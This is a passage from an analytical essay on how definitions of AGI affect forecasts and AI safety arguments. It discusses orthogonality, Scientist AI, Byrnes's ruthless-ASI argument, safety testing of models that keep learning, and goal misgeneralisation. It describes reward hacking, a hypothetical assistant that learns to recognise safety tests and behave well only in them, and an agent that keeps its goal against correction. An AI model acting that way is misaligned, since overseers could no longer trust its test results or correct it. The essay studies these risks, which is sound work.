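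*AI 2027* was therefore right that AI could speed up AI research before it learned as people do. Greenblatt had expected a smaller speed-up for 2026, between 1.15 and 1.3 times. The speed-up may not bring human-like learning sooner, because most of it comes from AI that assists people. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes Claude as at least as good as skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but much worse at choosing goals.

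OpenAI's staff similarly said that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people, though one researcher who works on the first stage of training credited an agent with important ideas. Another reported still being better at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

These findings are consistent with Benson-Tilsen's forecast, which allowed for faster work at the companies and denied only that the work leads to AGI. This also makes the forecast hard to test, because measured progress could double whether the missing ideas are getting closer or the companies are going quickly in the wrong direction. The accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI are more useful for testing it than the speed-up itself, and they suggest that the ability to choose what to work on is lagging but not absent.

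### Continual learning at the end of 2026

No measure of lasting learning is as prominent as time horizons, so Patel's forecast is harder to assess. Neither of his dates has arrived. The evidence on notes and updated parameters is mixed, and GPT-6 Astra, which learned ARC-AGI's unfamiliar games almost perfectly, still seems to discard what it learns in one task before starting the next.

A longer time horizon would not show that Patel's event had occurred, because a model may learn a great deal while completing a 27-hour task and retain none of it. To test for the event, an employer would need to give a model the same job for six months, record the quality of its work each week, and compare its improvement with that of a new employee. A model that started at a high level and did not improve would fail this test, even if it were worth more than the employee.

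Patel may therefore have overestimated the economic importance of learning on the job, even if his argument about learning itself is right. He assumed that without it, models would remain useful mainly for fragments of work. The rise in OpenAI's success rates suggests that models can take over increasingly long fragments anyway. But OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs and only 25% of attempts at writing code for the systems that run its models. These uneven results look more like separately acquired skills than an ability to learn whatever a job requires.

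### Did the proofs of 2026 need new concepts?

Mathematics should give better evidence about concepts, because many of its great advances came with new ones. In 2025 Demski complained that language models' proofs of new theorems usually contained a basic mistake, often assuming the theorem itself, and that newer models only made the mistakes harder to spot. This was out of date by late 2026, when AI systems were writing proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and had solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

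Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Rodriguez mentions another, 87-year-old problem that AI helped settle. Demski had guessed that Benson-Tilsen expected the models of 2027 to have memorised the research literature without being able to add to it. If Demski guessed correctly, these results show that Benson-Tilsen's expectation was wrong.

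But a proof can be new without containing a new concept. In the 1830s Évariste Galois used the idea of a group, which describes the symmetries of an object, to explain why some equations have no solution by a standard formula. Mathematicians later used groups in geometry, physics and chemistry. Someone else might settle an equally famous question with an ingenious example, built entirely from familiar parts, that nobody uses again. Lean would accept both proofs, but its check would not show which one contained a new concept.

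Mathematicians' accounts so far are mostly about where methods came from. Tristan Buckmaster told Live Science that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing about unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's earlier use of its coding tool could not have influenced its model. The dispute matters far more to someone who defines intelligence by originating ideas than to someone who defines it by solving problems.

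A clearer case is the record for the rank of an elliptic curve, a measure of how rich the solutions to the curve's equation are. *Quanta Magazine* reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted searches had raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32. This is a real advance, but it builds on a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

A concept can be new even if it extends known ideas, since in a formal sense all mathematics combines older ideas. For example, anyone can replace each defined term in a Lean proof with its definition until only the basic terms remain. The idea of a group was valuable because it made so many later proofs shorter and easier to find. The same standard could apply to AI. A model would have contributed a new concept if it introduced a definition in one proof and people or other models then relied on it for unrelated problems.

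By that standard, it is too early to judge the proofs of 2026, most of which are only weeks or months old. They have greatly weakened the view that models can only repeat what people have written, and they fit Demski's prediction that better theorem-proving would require more inventive reasoning. They are weaker evidence that models form concepts as good scientists do. A definition by concept formation is also awkward for forecasters, since people may be able to date the arrival of AGI only years afterwards, when they can see which ideas lasted.

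### What each definition is waiting for

| Definition | What would count as arrival | Evidence in December 2026 | What would change the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at well-specified tasks | AI completes month-long tasks at least half the time | Horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months | A change in the doubling time, or much worse results on tasks that involve other people |
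| Automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs | Employers could hand over whole jobs | OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, with large differences between kinds of work | Faster or slower gains on messy work inside ordinary companies |
| Efficient learning of new tasks | AI picks up any skill a person can, from as little experience | Near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI's games, which cover few human skills | Similar efficiency, or a clear failure, in practical work that no developer prepared for |
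| Lasting learning on the job | AI improves over six months as a new employee would | Notes and retraining help in some cases, but neither matches a person | A model that keeps improving in one job without a new release |
| Forming new concepts | AI originates ideas about as good as a scientist's, at a similar rate | New proofs of famous problems, with little evidence yet that others can reuse their ideas | Mathematicians adopting an AI's definitions for unrelated problems |
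| The brain's structure or methods | A machine works, or at least learns, as a brain does | Success at tasks doesn't measure this | A tested theory of how the brain learns, and a machine built on it |

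## How the choice of definition changes safety arguments

A different definition can move a forecast by decades. It can also break an argument about safety, if the argument needs a word to mean one thing in its first premise and something else in its second. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think this has happened to the best-known argument that AI threatens human survival. They set it out in three steps:

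1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses a risk of human extinction.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the second premise the orthogonality thesis in 2012. His usual example of a bizarre goal is making as many paperclips as possible. A superintelligent machine with that goal might use the whole Earth, including the people on it, as raw material.

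### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as something that far outperforms people in almost every kind of thinking, and a machine would presumably need that breadth to escape control. The second premise is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to achieve a goal that is already fixed. Legg and Hutter's measure is instrumental in this sense, because the rewards come from the environment and the agent cannot revise them.

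If both premises are about general intelligence, the second looks false. People can think about their goals, decide that some are foolish and act on that decision. Even someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could do this, so a machine that thinks better than people in almost every way should be able to do it too.

Now suppose both are about instrumental intelligence. Go programs already play better than any person and threaten nobody, because they have information only about the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to work out that it cannot win if someone switches it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare this to the difference between a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow an order, and a general, who keeps reconsidering which battles are worth fighting. They see no reason why a program that can think of bribery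 could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent paperclip maker could consider whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal, but it would judge "better" by the only standard it has at that moment, the number of paperclips. Changing goals would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so it would keep the goal it had.

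Häggström allows for exceptions. Suppose a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the machine adopts ecosystem protection as its goal, and offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The machine would then change its goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

Häggström also admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal of this kind. That assumption would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold. Even if they did, people might not be safe. For example, if the true morality required maximising pleasure, a superintelligence might replace human brains with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

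Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, thinks the third condition is less reassuring than it seems. Some philosophers count a judgement that an act is wrong as sincere only if it comes with some motivation to avoid the act. If a machine wrote excellent ethics papers and then killed everyone to make paperclips, these philosophers would conclude that its judgements had not been sincere, but their definition would not have prevented the deaths.

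### Doing without the word

Müller and Cannon have found a real ambiguity, but the argument can be restated without it. The first premise can use "much better than people at planning, persuasion, engineering and breaking into computers" instead of "superintelligent", and the second can use "any level of these abilities" instead of "any level of intelligence". Both premises are then about the same abilities, so the argument no longer depends on an ambiguous word. Someone who thinks real intelligence includes choosing worthwhile goals can still say that the paperclip maker isn't intelligent, but it would be just as dangerous.

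Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly reject any direct step from advanced intelligence to extinction. They ask instead how much a system can do without supervision, what it can access, and which safeguards would have to fail. Müller and Cannon also accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

The restated argument still needs support for its second premise. According to Dung, a critic would have to show that a system needs particular goals to acquire certain abilities. Reinforcement learning so far suggests otherwise, because developers can train a system to do well by almost any measure of reward, even a silly one. Some game-playing systems, for example, have learned to move in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn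 the full range of abilities needed in the real world from just any reward.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence and values are not separate, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. If the same is true of machines, defining AI by learning is more useful for safety arguments than defining it by performance, because it directs attention to the process that would shape both abilities and goals. But the values a system learns need not be kind, for example if it learned everything it knew by being rewarded for sales.

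Safety arguments also need to distinguish what is possible from what is likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reads the orthogonality thesis modestly, as the claim that skill at reasoning about means does not guarantee any particular final goal. On this reading, we can't assume that a capable system will have good goals, but the thesis doesn't show that bad goals are probable. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people often defend the modest claim and then rely on the stronger one.

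The definition also matters in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, an online discussion that Cannon started. A critic offered a counterexample, AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that would need far too much computation to build. It would be extraordinarily good at getting rewards, and its goal would never change. The reply was that AIXI cannot reason about its goals at all, so it doesn't show that a system could reason about its goals and leave them unchanged. AIXI-tl is superintelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition, but it lacks the ability to reason about its goals, which every adult has and which is part of intelligence in the general sense.

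### Does "superintelligence" make sense?

Wang thinks that whether superintelligence is possible depends on how intelligence is defined. Under a capability definition, it is possible and perhaps inevitable, because the set of problems machines can solve keeps growing while the set humans can solve stays roughly the same. He thinks it is not possible under a definition by principles, such as his own, because anyone who built such a system would have understood the principles of intelligence well enough to program them. The machine might solve some problems better than its builders, but they could still understand it because it would follow principles they already knew. Wang would call anything wholly beyond human understanding an "artificial god", and he sees no use in discussing it.

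Minimax, the principle Deep Blue followed, is easy to learn, and the engineers who built the machine understood it completely. They still could not have beaten it at chess, or predicted its moves without running the search. To keep a machine safe, people need to anticipate what it will do and be able to stop it, and knowing the principle it follows may not help much with either.

Wang's claim also assumes that people build intelligence by first understanding it. Wang works this way, but language model developers don't. They understand the training procedure far better than the billions of numbers it produces, so a trained system could follow the right principles without anyone knowing what they were.

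Wang's later idea of intelligence as a rate of improvement does not make the human rate the maximum. Two systems could follow the same principles, and the one with a million times as much memory and computing power could learn much faster. Wang can say that this would be more of the same intelligence and not a higher kind. But the argument about extinction depends only on people being unable to control the machine, so avoiding the word "superintelligence" does not reduce the danger.

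He is more convincing when he says that talk of an AI "improving its own intelligence" means little until someone specifies what would improve. An AI could make its successor faster at known tasks or able to learn more from each example, and these two improvements may raise different safety problems.

### Drexler's child and expert

Eric Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, *Reframing Superintelligence*, traces much of the fear of AI to another ambiguity. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly, and an expert intelligent for what the expert can already do. The two go together in humans, so people easily assume that a superintelligent machine would have both. Drexler separates them with the example of an expert who, like Henry Molaison, can no longer form long-term memories but still solves problems brilliantly.

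AI developers routinely separate learning from use, since they can freeze a model when they release it. Many copies can gather experience at the same time, and developers can pool it to train a new version for every user to download. Even in reinforcement learning, rewards shape a system's behaviour only during training.

This matters to Drexler because control depends on predictable behaviour. If competence required continual learning, every highly capable system would keep changing and might become unstable. Otherwise, people could get superhuman performance from systems that do not change after testing. He proposes a collection of AI services, each with a limited job, such as designing a product, predicting whether people would approve of it, or looking for faults in the design. Developing new services would be another such job, so AI could greatly speed up AI research without any single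 system that rewrites itself and pursues its own plans.

Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis to support his own position. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, then even a highly intelligent system can have a small goal that ends when its task is done. A superhuman translator, for example, could have no goal beyond translating the document it is given.

The obvious weakness of Drexler's argument is that people may want more than services. An owner who only wants more money would gain a great deal from an agent that can be told to earn it and left alone. Drexler accepts that people could combine services into dangerous agents, and that agents might also emerge unintentionally. In a later update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he still considered strongly self-modifying agents a concern but thought there was much less reason to want them. He noted that the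 most striking uses of AI in AI development involved language models producing training data for other language models.

His distinction between learning and competence has held up better than his hope that developers would have little use for agents. Companies do release language models in fixed versions, as he described, but they also use them as agents because customers want whole tasks done. Separating learning from competence makes a system easier to test, but it does not make the system safe, because a frozen agent can do a lot of harm before the next version replaces it.

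### A scientist that doesn't act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty, so that when several theories fit, the answer would reflect all of them. A language model trained on human text learns to write what a person would have written, whereas a Scientist AI should work out what in the world caused the person to write it.

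One proposed use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail for AI agents. Suppose an agent at a hospital plans to delete old files, and the Scientist AI estimates a 3% chance that this would seriously harm a patient. The hospital's limit is 1%, so the software blocks the deletion. The Scientist AI only supplies the estimate and has no goals that depend on the outcome.

Whether a Scientist AI could be AGI depends on the definition. It would satisfy a definition based on learning or concept extraction, perhaps better than any existing system. It would fail OpenAI's definition, which requires autonomy, and Legg and Hutter's formula could not be applied to it until someone connected its answers to actions. The claim that AGI must be an agent may therefore follow from the speaker's definition rather than from a discovery about minds.

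The main practical objection concerns that last connection. A short program could ask the Scientist AI which action would most increase profits, carry out the answer, and ask again. The result would be an agent with an excellent model of the world. Bengio and his colleagues know that people could misuse the system this way, so its safety depends partly on who has access. The system's answers can also change the world they describe. If investors trust a prediction that a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and make it true, so training that rewards accuracy could favour self-fulfilling predictions. Developers could train the system to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer, though some answers would then be less useful.

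The 2025 paper set out a research plan, not a finished system. In June of that year, Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to pursue it.

### Byrnes on ruthlessness

Byrnes doubts that the most powerful kind of learning is possible without goals. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), he predicts that unless somebody invents a technique to prevent this, artificial superintelligence will lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its goals, with no concern for who lives or dies.

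Byrnes's argument starts with an AI that could run a company for years or establish a new science. Random actions would almost never achieve such things, so something must explain how the AI finds the right actions. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice.

- In imitation, the system predicts what a skilled person would do and does that. He thinks today's language models get nearly all their ability this way, and that they are not ruthless because most of the people they imitate are not.
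- In consequentialism, the system has preferences about the future and searches for actions that bring it about. Reinforcement learning and planning programs work like this.

A search for whatever works will also find methods nobody wanted. If the objective is to make a person happy, drugging the person scores well. If the system loses points for lying, it learns to avoid getting caught lying. Byrnes says that researchers who built such systems before language models became dominant saw this kind of behaviour constantly.

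As in his argument about frozen models, Byrnes thinks imitation cannot go far beyond its examples. Humans invented writing, science and industry over thousands of years without anyone supplying training data from outside. If millions of AI systems were sealed in a simulated world for the equivalent of that time, they would have to keep learning to match this, and something would have to select which new ideas they kept. Byrnes thinks errors would pile up unless that selection depended on consequences. The influence of the original human text would also fade. If each simulated century added as much training material as the systems started with, human text would be half of the total after one century and about 9% after ten.

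Byrnes concludes that it makes little difference whether superintelligence grows out of language models or replaces them, because its power would come from consequentialism either way. He thinks the problem could be solved. Human brains also learn from consequences, yet most people are not ruthless, which he attributes to evolved social instincts. He researches how those instincts work and whether developers could give machines something similar.

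### Are there only two explanations?

Several readers objected to the choice between imitation and consequentialism because people constantly change their minds when something surprises them, which is neither. Byrnes answers that surprise corrects beliefs about the world but does not determine what a system should do next, and that even quiet thinking involves choosing what to think about.

This exchange applies to Scientist AI, which would judge its theories by how well they predict data. That standard doesn't require the system to have a goal of changing anything outside itself. Byrnes would reply that a person or a system must still choose which experiments to run and which ideas to pursue, and that a system rewarded for choosing well has acquired a goal. If people made these choices, the system would be safer but slower. How much slower is an empirical question that neither side has answered.

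Another objection is that developers could keep teaching good character as long as the system keeps learning. People interpret new experiences through values they already hold, which often strengthens those values, and a machine might do the same. One reader put the chance that this would work for human-level systems above 50% but was less confident about superintelligence. Byrnes replies that such training works now because, in human writing, people who promise to be honest usually are honest afterward. The further a system drifts from that writing, the less reason there is to expect a promise of honesty to lead to honest behavior. Developers could use a separate, frozen model as a judge, but a strong learner might learn to fool it.

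A third complaint is that Byrnes's picture of language models is dated. Developers now do much more training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which is closer to consequentialism than to imitation. If that training has produced much of the recent progress, models have already learned from the consequences of their outputs without becoming ruthless in Byrnes's sense, and the change he fears may be more gradual than he suggests. If it has only refined abilities that came from imitation, as he believes, the models' present good behaviour is weak evidence about how future systems will behave.

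In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, Byrnes put the chance of disaster at about 90%. Shapira had become slightly more hopeful after using coding agents that finished difficult work and then waited for the next instruction. Byrnes asked him to distinguish what an AI can do from the algorithm that lets it do so. If AI is defined by performance, those agents are evidence that powerful AI can be obedient, but if it is defined by open-ended learning, they are not yet the kind of system in dispute. Both readings are consistent, but someone who is reassured by the coding agents and then builds an open-ended learner is unknowingly relying on evidence about a different kind of system. The 90% estimate still seems too high, because the argument's central claim, that only two explanations work, rests mainly on nobody having found a third.

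### When a tested system keeps learning

A system that learns during use causes problems for safety testing even if it never becomes ruthless. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that safety tests of a frozen model apply to the model people use because the two are the same. If the model's parameters keep changing after release, the test results describe a version that is no longer in use.

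The essay describes a hypothetical programming assistant, CodeBot, that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. It picks up attack methods from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It also learns that people who argue with a refusal are usually legitimate, and gradually refuses less. It might also learn to recognise safety tests by their style and behave more cautiously in them than elsewhere. All of this can happen without anyone attacking CodeBot or intending the changes. The same parameters hold its skills and its safety training, so learning more of one can overwrite the other.

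Frequent testing can miss a gradual decline in safety. Suppose, as an invented example, that CodeBot refuses 99% of dangerous requests at release and that each week of learning lowers the rate by 1% of its current value. A weekly test of 200 requests would typically find two failures at release and four a week later, a difference that could easily be chance. After 26 weeks the rate would be about 76%. A tester who compared each week only with the week before might never raise an alarm, so testers need to compare each result with that of the model that originally passed. The model can also learn from repeated tests, and it may learn to pass them.

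The Oxford initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift before someone must test it again, keeping records of what it has learned, and separating the parts responsible for safety from the parts that learn. It also hopes researchers could monitor the internal mechanisms behind refusals after every update, since those mechanisms might decay before behaviour changes, but neither this monitoring nor the other methods are ready.

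The initiative excludes systems that only store notes, on the grounds that people can delete a harmful document but do not know how to remove a harmful habit from a model's parameters. This is a good reason to worry more about changing parameters, but notes can also change what a frozen model does, so it does not justify trusting old tests of the model as its file of notes grows. A safety test has to treat everything that can alter behaviour as part of the system, whether or not a definition of learning counts it.

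### The coin at the end of the level

Freezing a system doesn't help if it has already learned the wrong thing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents often ran skilfully past it to the end.

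The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agents' skills carried over to new levels but the intended goal did not. The reward was correctly specified, since it was always for the coin, but "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" fitted every training level equally well. By Mitchell's definition, with P measured on levels like those in training, the agents had learned the game. To find out which concept the agents had extracted, the researchers had to test them on levels where the coin was not at the right-hand end.

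Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposes a remedy that he calls concept extrapolation. A learner should not settle on one concept when several fit. It should keep the alternatives, look for new situations in which they disagree, and find out which one people meant. In CoinRun it would work like this:

1. After training, the learner keeps both candidates, "coin" and "right-hand end".
2. It meets a level with the coin halfway along. The first candidate predicts a reward at the coin, and the second predicts one at the end.
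3. The learner asks a person which is correct, and a single answer eliminates one candidate.
4. If nobody is available, it takes the coin and then runs to the end, which satisfies both.

Mitchell's version-space procedure did the same when it queried small objects that were not red. A neural network, however, does not come with a list of the concepts it might have learned, so the hard part is producing that list. If "touch something yellow" is not on it, the learner would have no reason to query a yellow rock. If Wentworth is right that different minds converge on similar concepts, the intended concept is at least likely to be on the list.

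Acting cautiously is also harder outside games. In CoinRun an agent can satisfy both candidate goals, but two ideas of human welfare may call for opposite actions. In some new situations, people have not decided how their own concept applies. Someone asked whether a perfect simulation of a happy life counts as happiness may have no answer, so the learner would be asking them to extend the concept rather than report it.

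### Teaching values that carry over

Developers of language models face the same problem when they try to teach honesty or concern for others, because training can cover only a small fraction of the situations a model will encounter. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested several methods on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the model's own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

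Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. Under a purely behavioural definition of good values based on that one test, this method would have counted as a success. The advice training is more encouraging because giving advice is a different task from facing the dilemma, and some effect of the training carried over from one to the other. One would expect this if the model had extracted a fairly general concept, although the result doesn't show what the concept was.

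Lindsey is more pessimistic in a December update from Anthropic's interpretability team, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found that some methods generalize much better than others, while Lindsey describes what often happens. Together, they make it risky to infer that a model has the intended values from its good conduct in familiar situations.

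An auditor can get better evidence by excluding whole kinds of situation from training and then testing the model on them, as *MatheMagic* did with kinds of mathematical rule. If the model keeps learning, the auditor would also need new kinds of situation for later tests, because each kind stops being unfamiliar once the model has learned from it.
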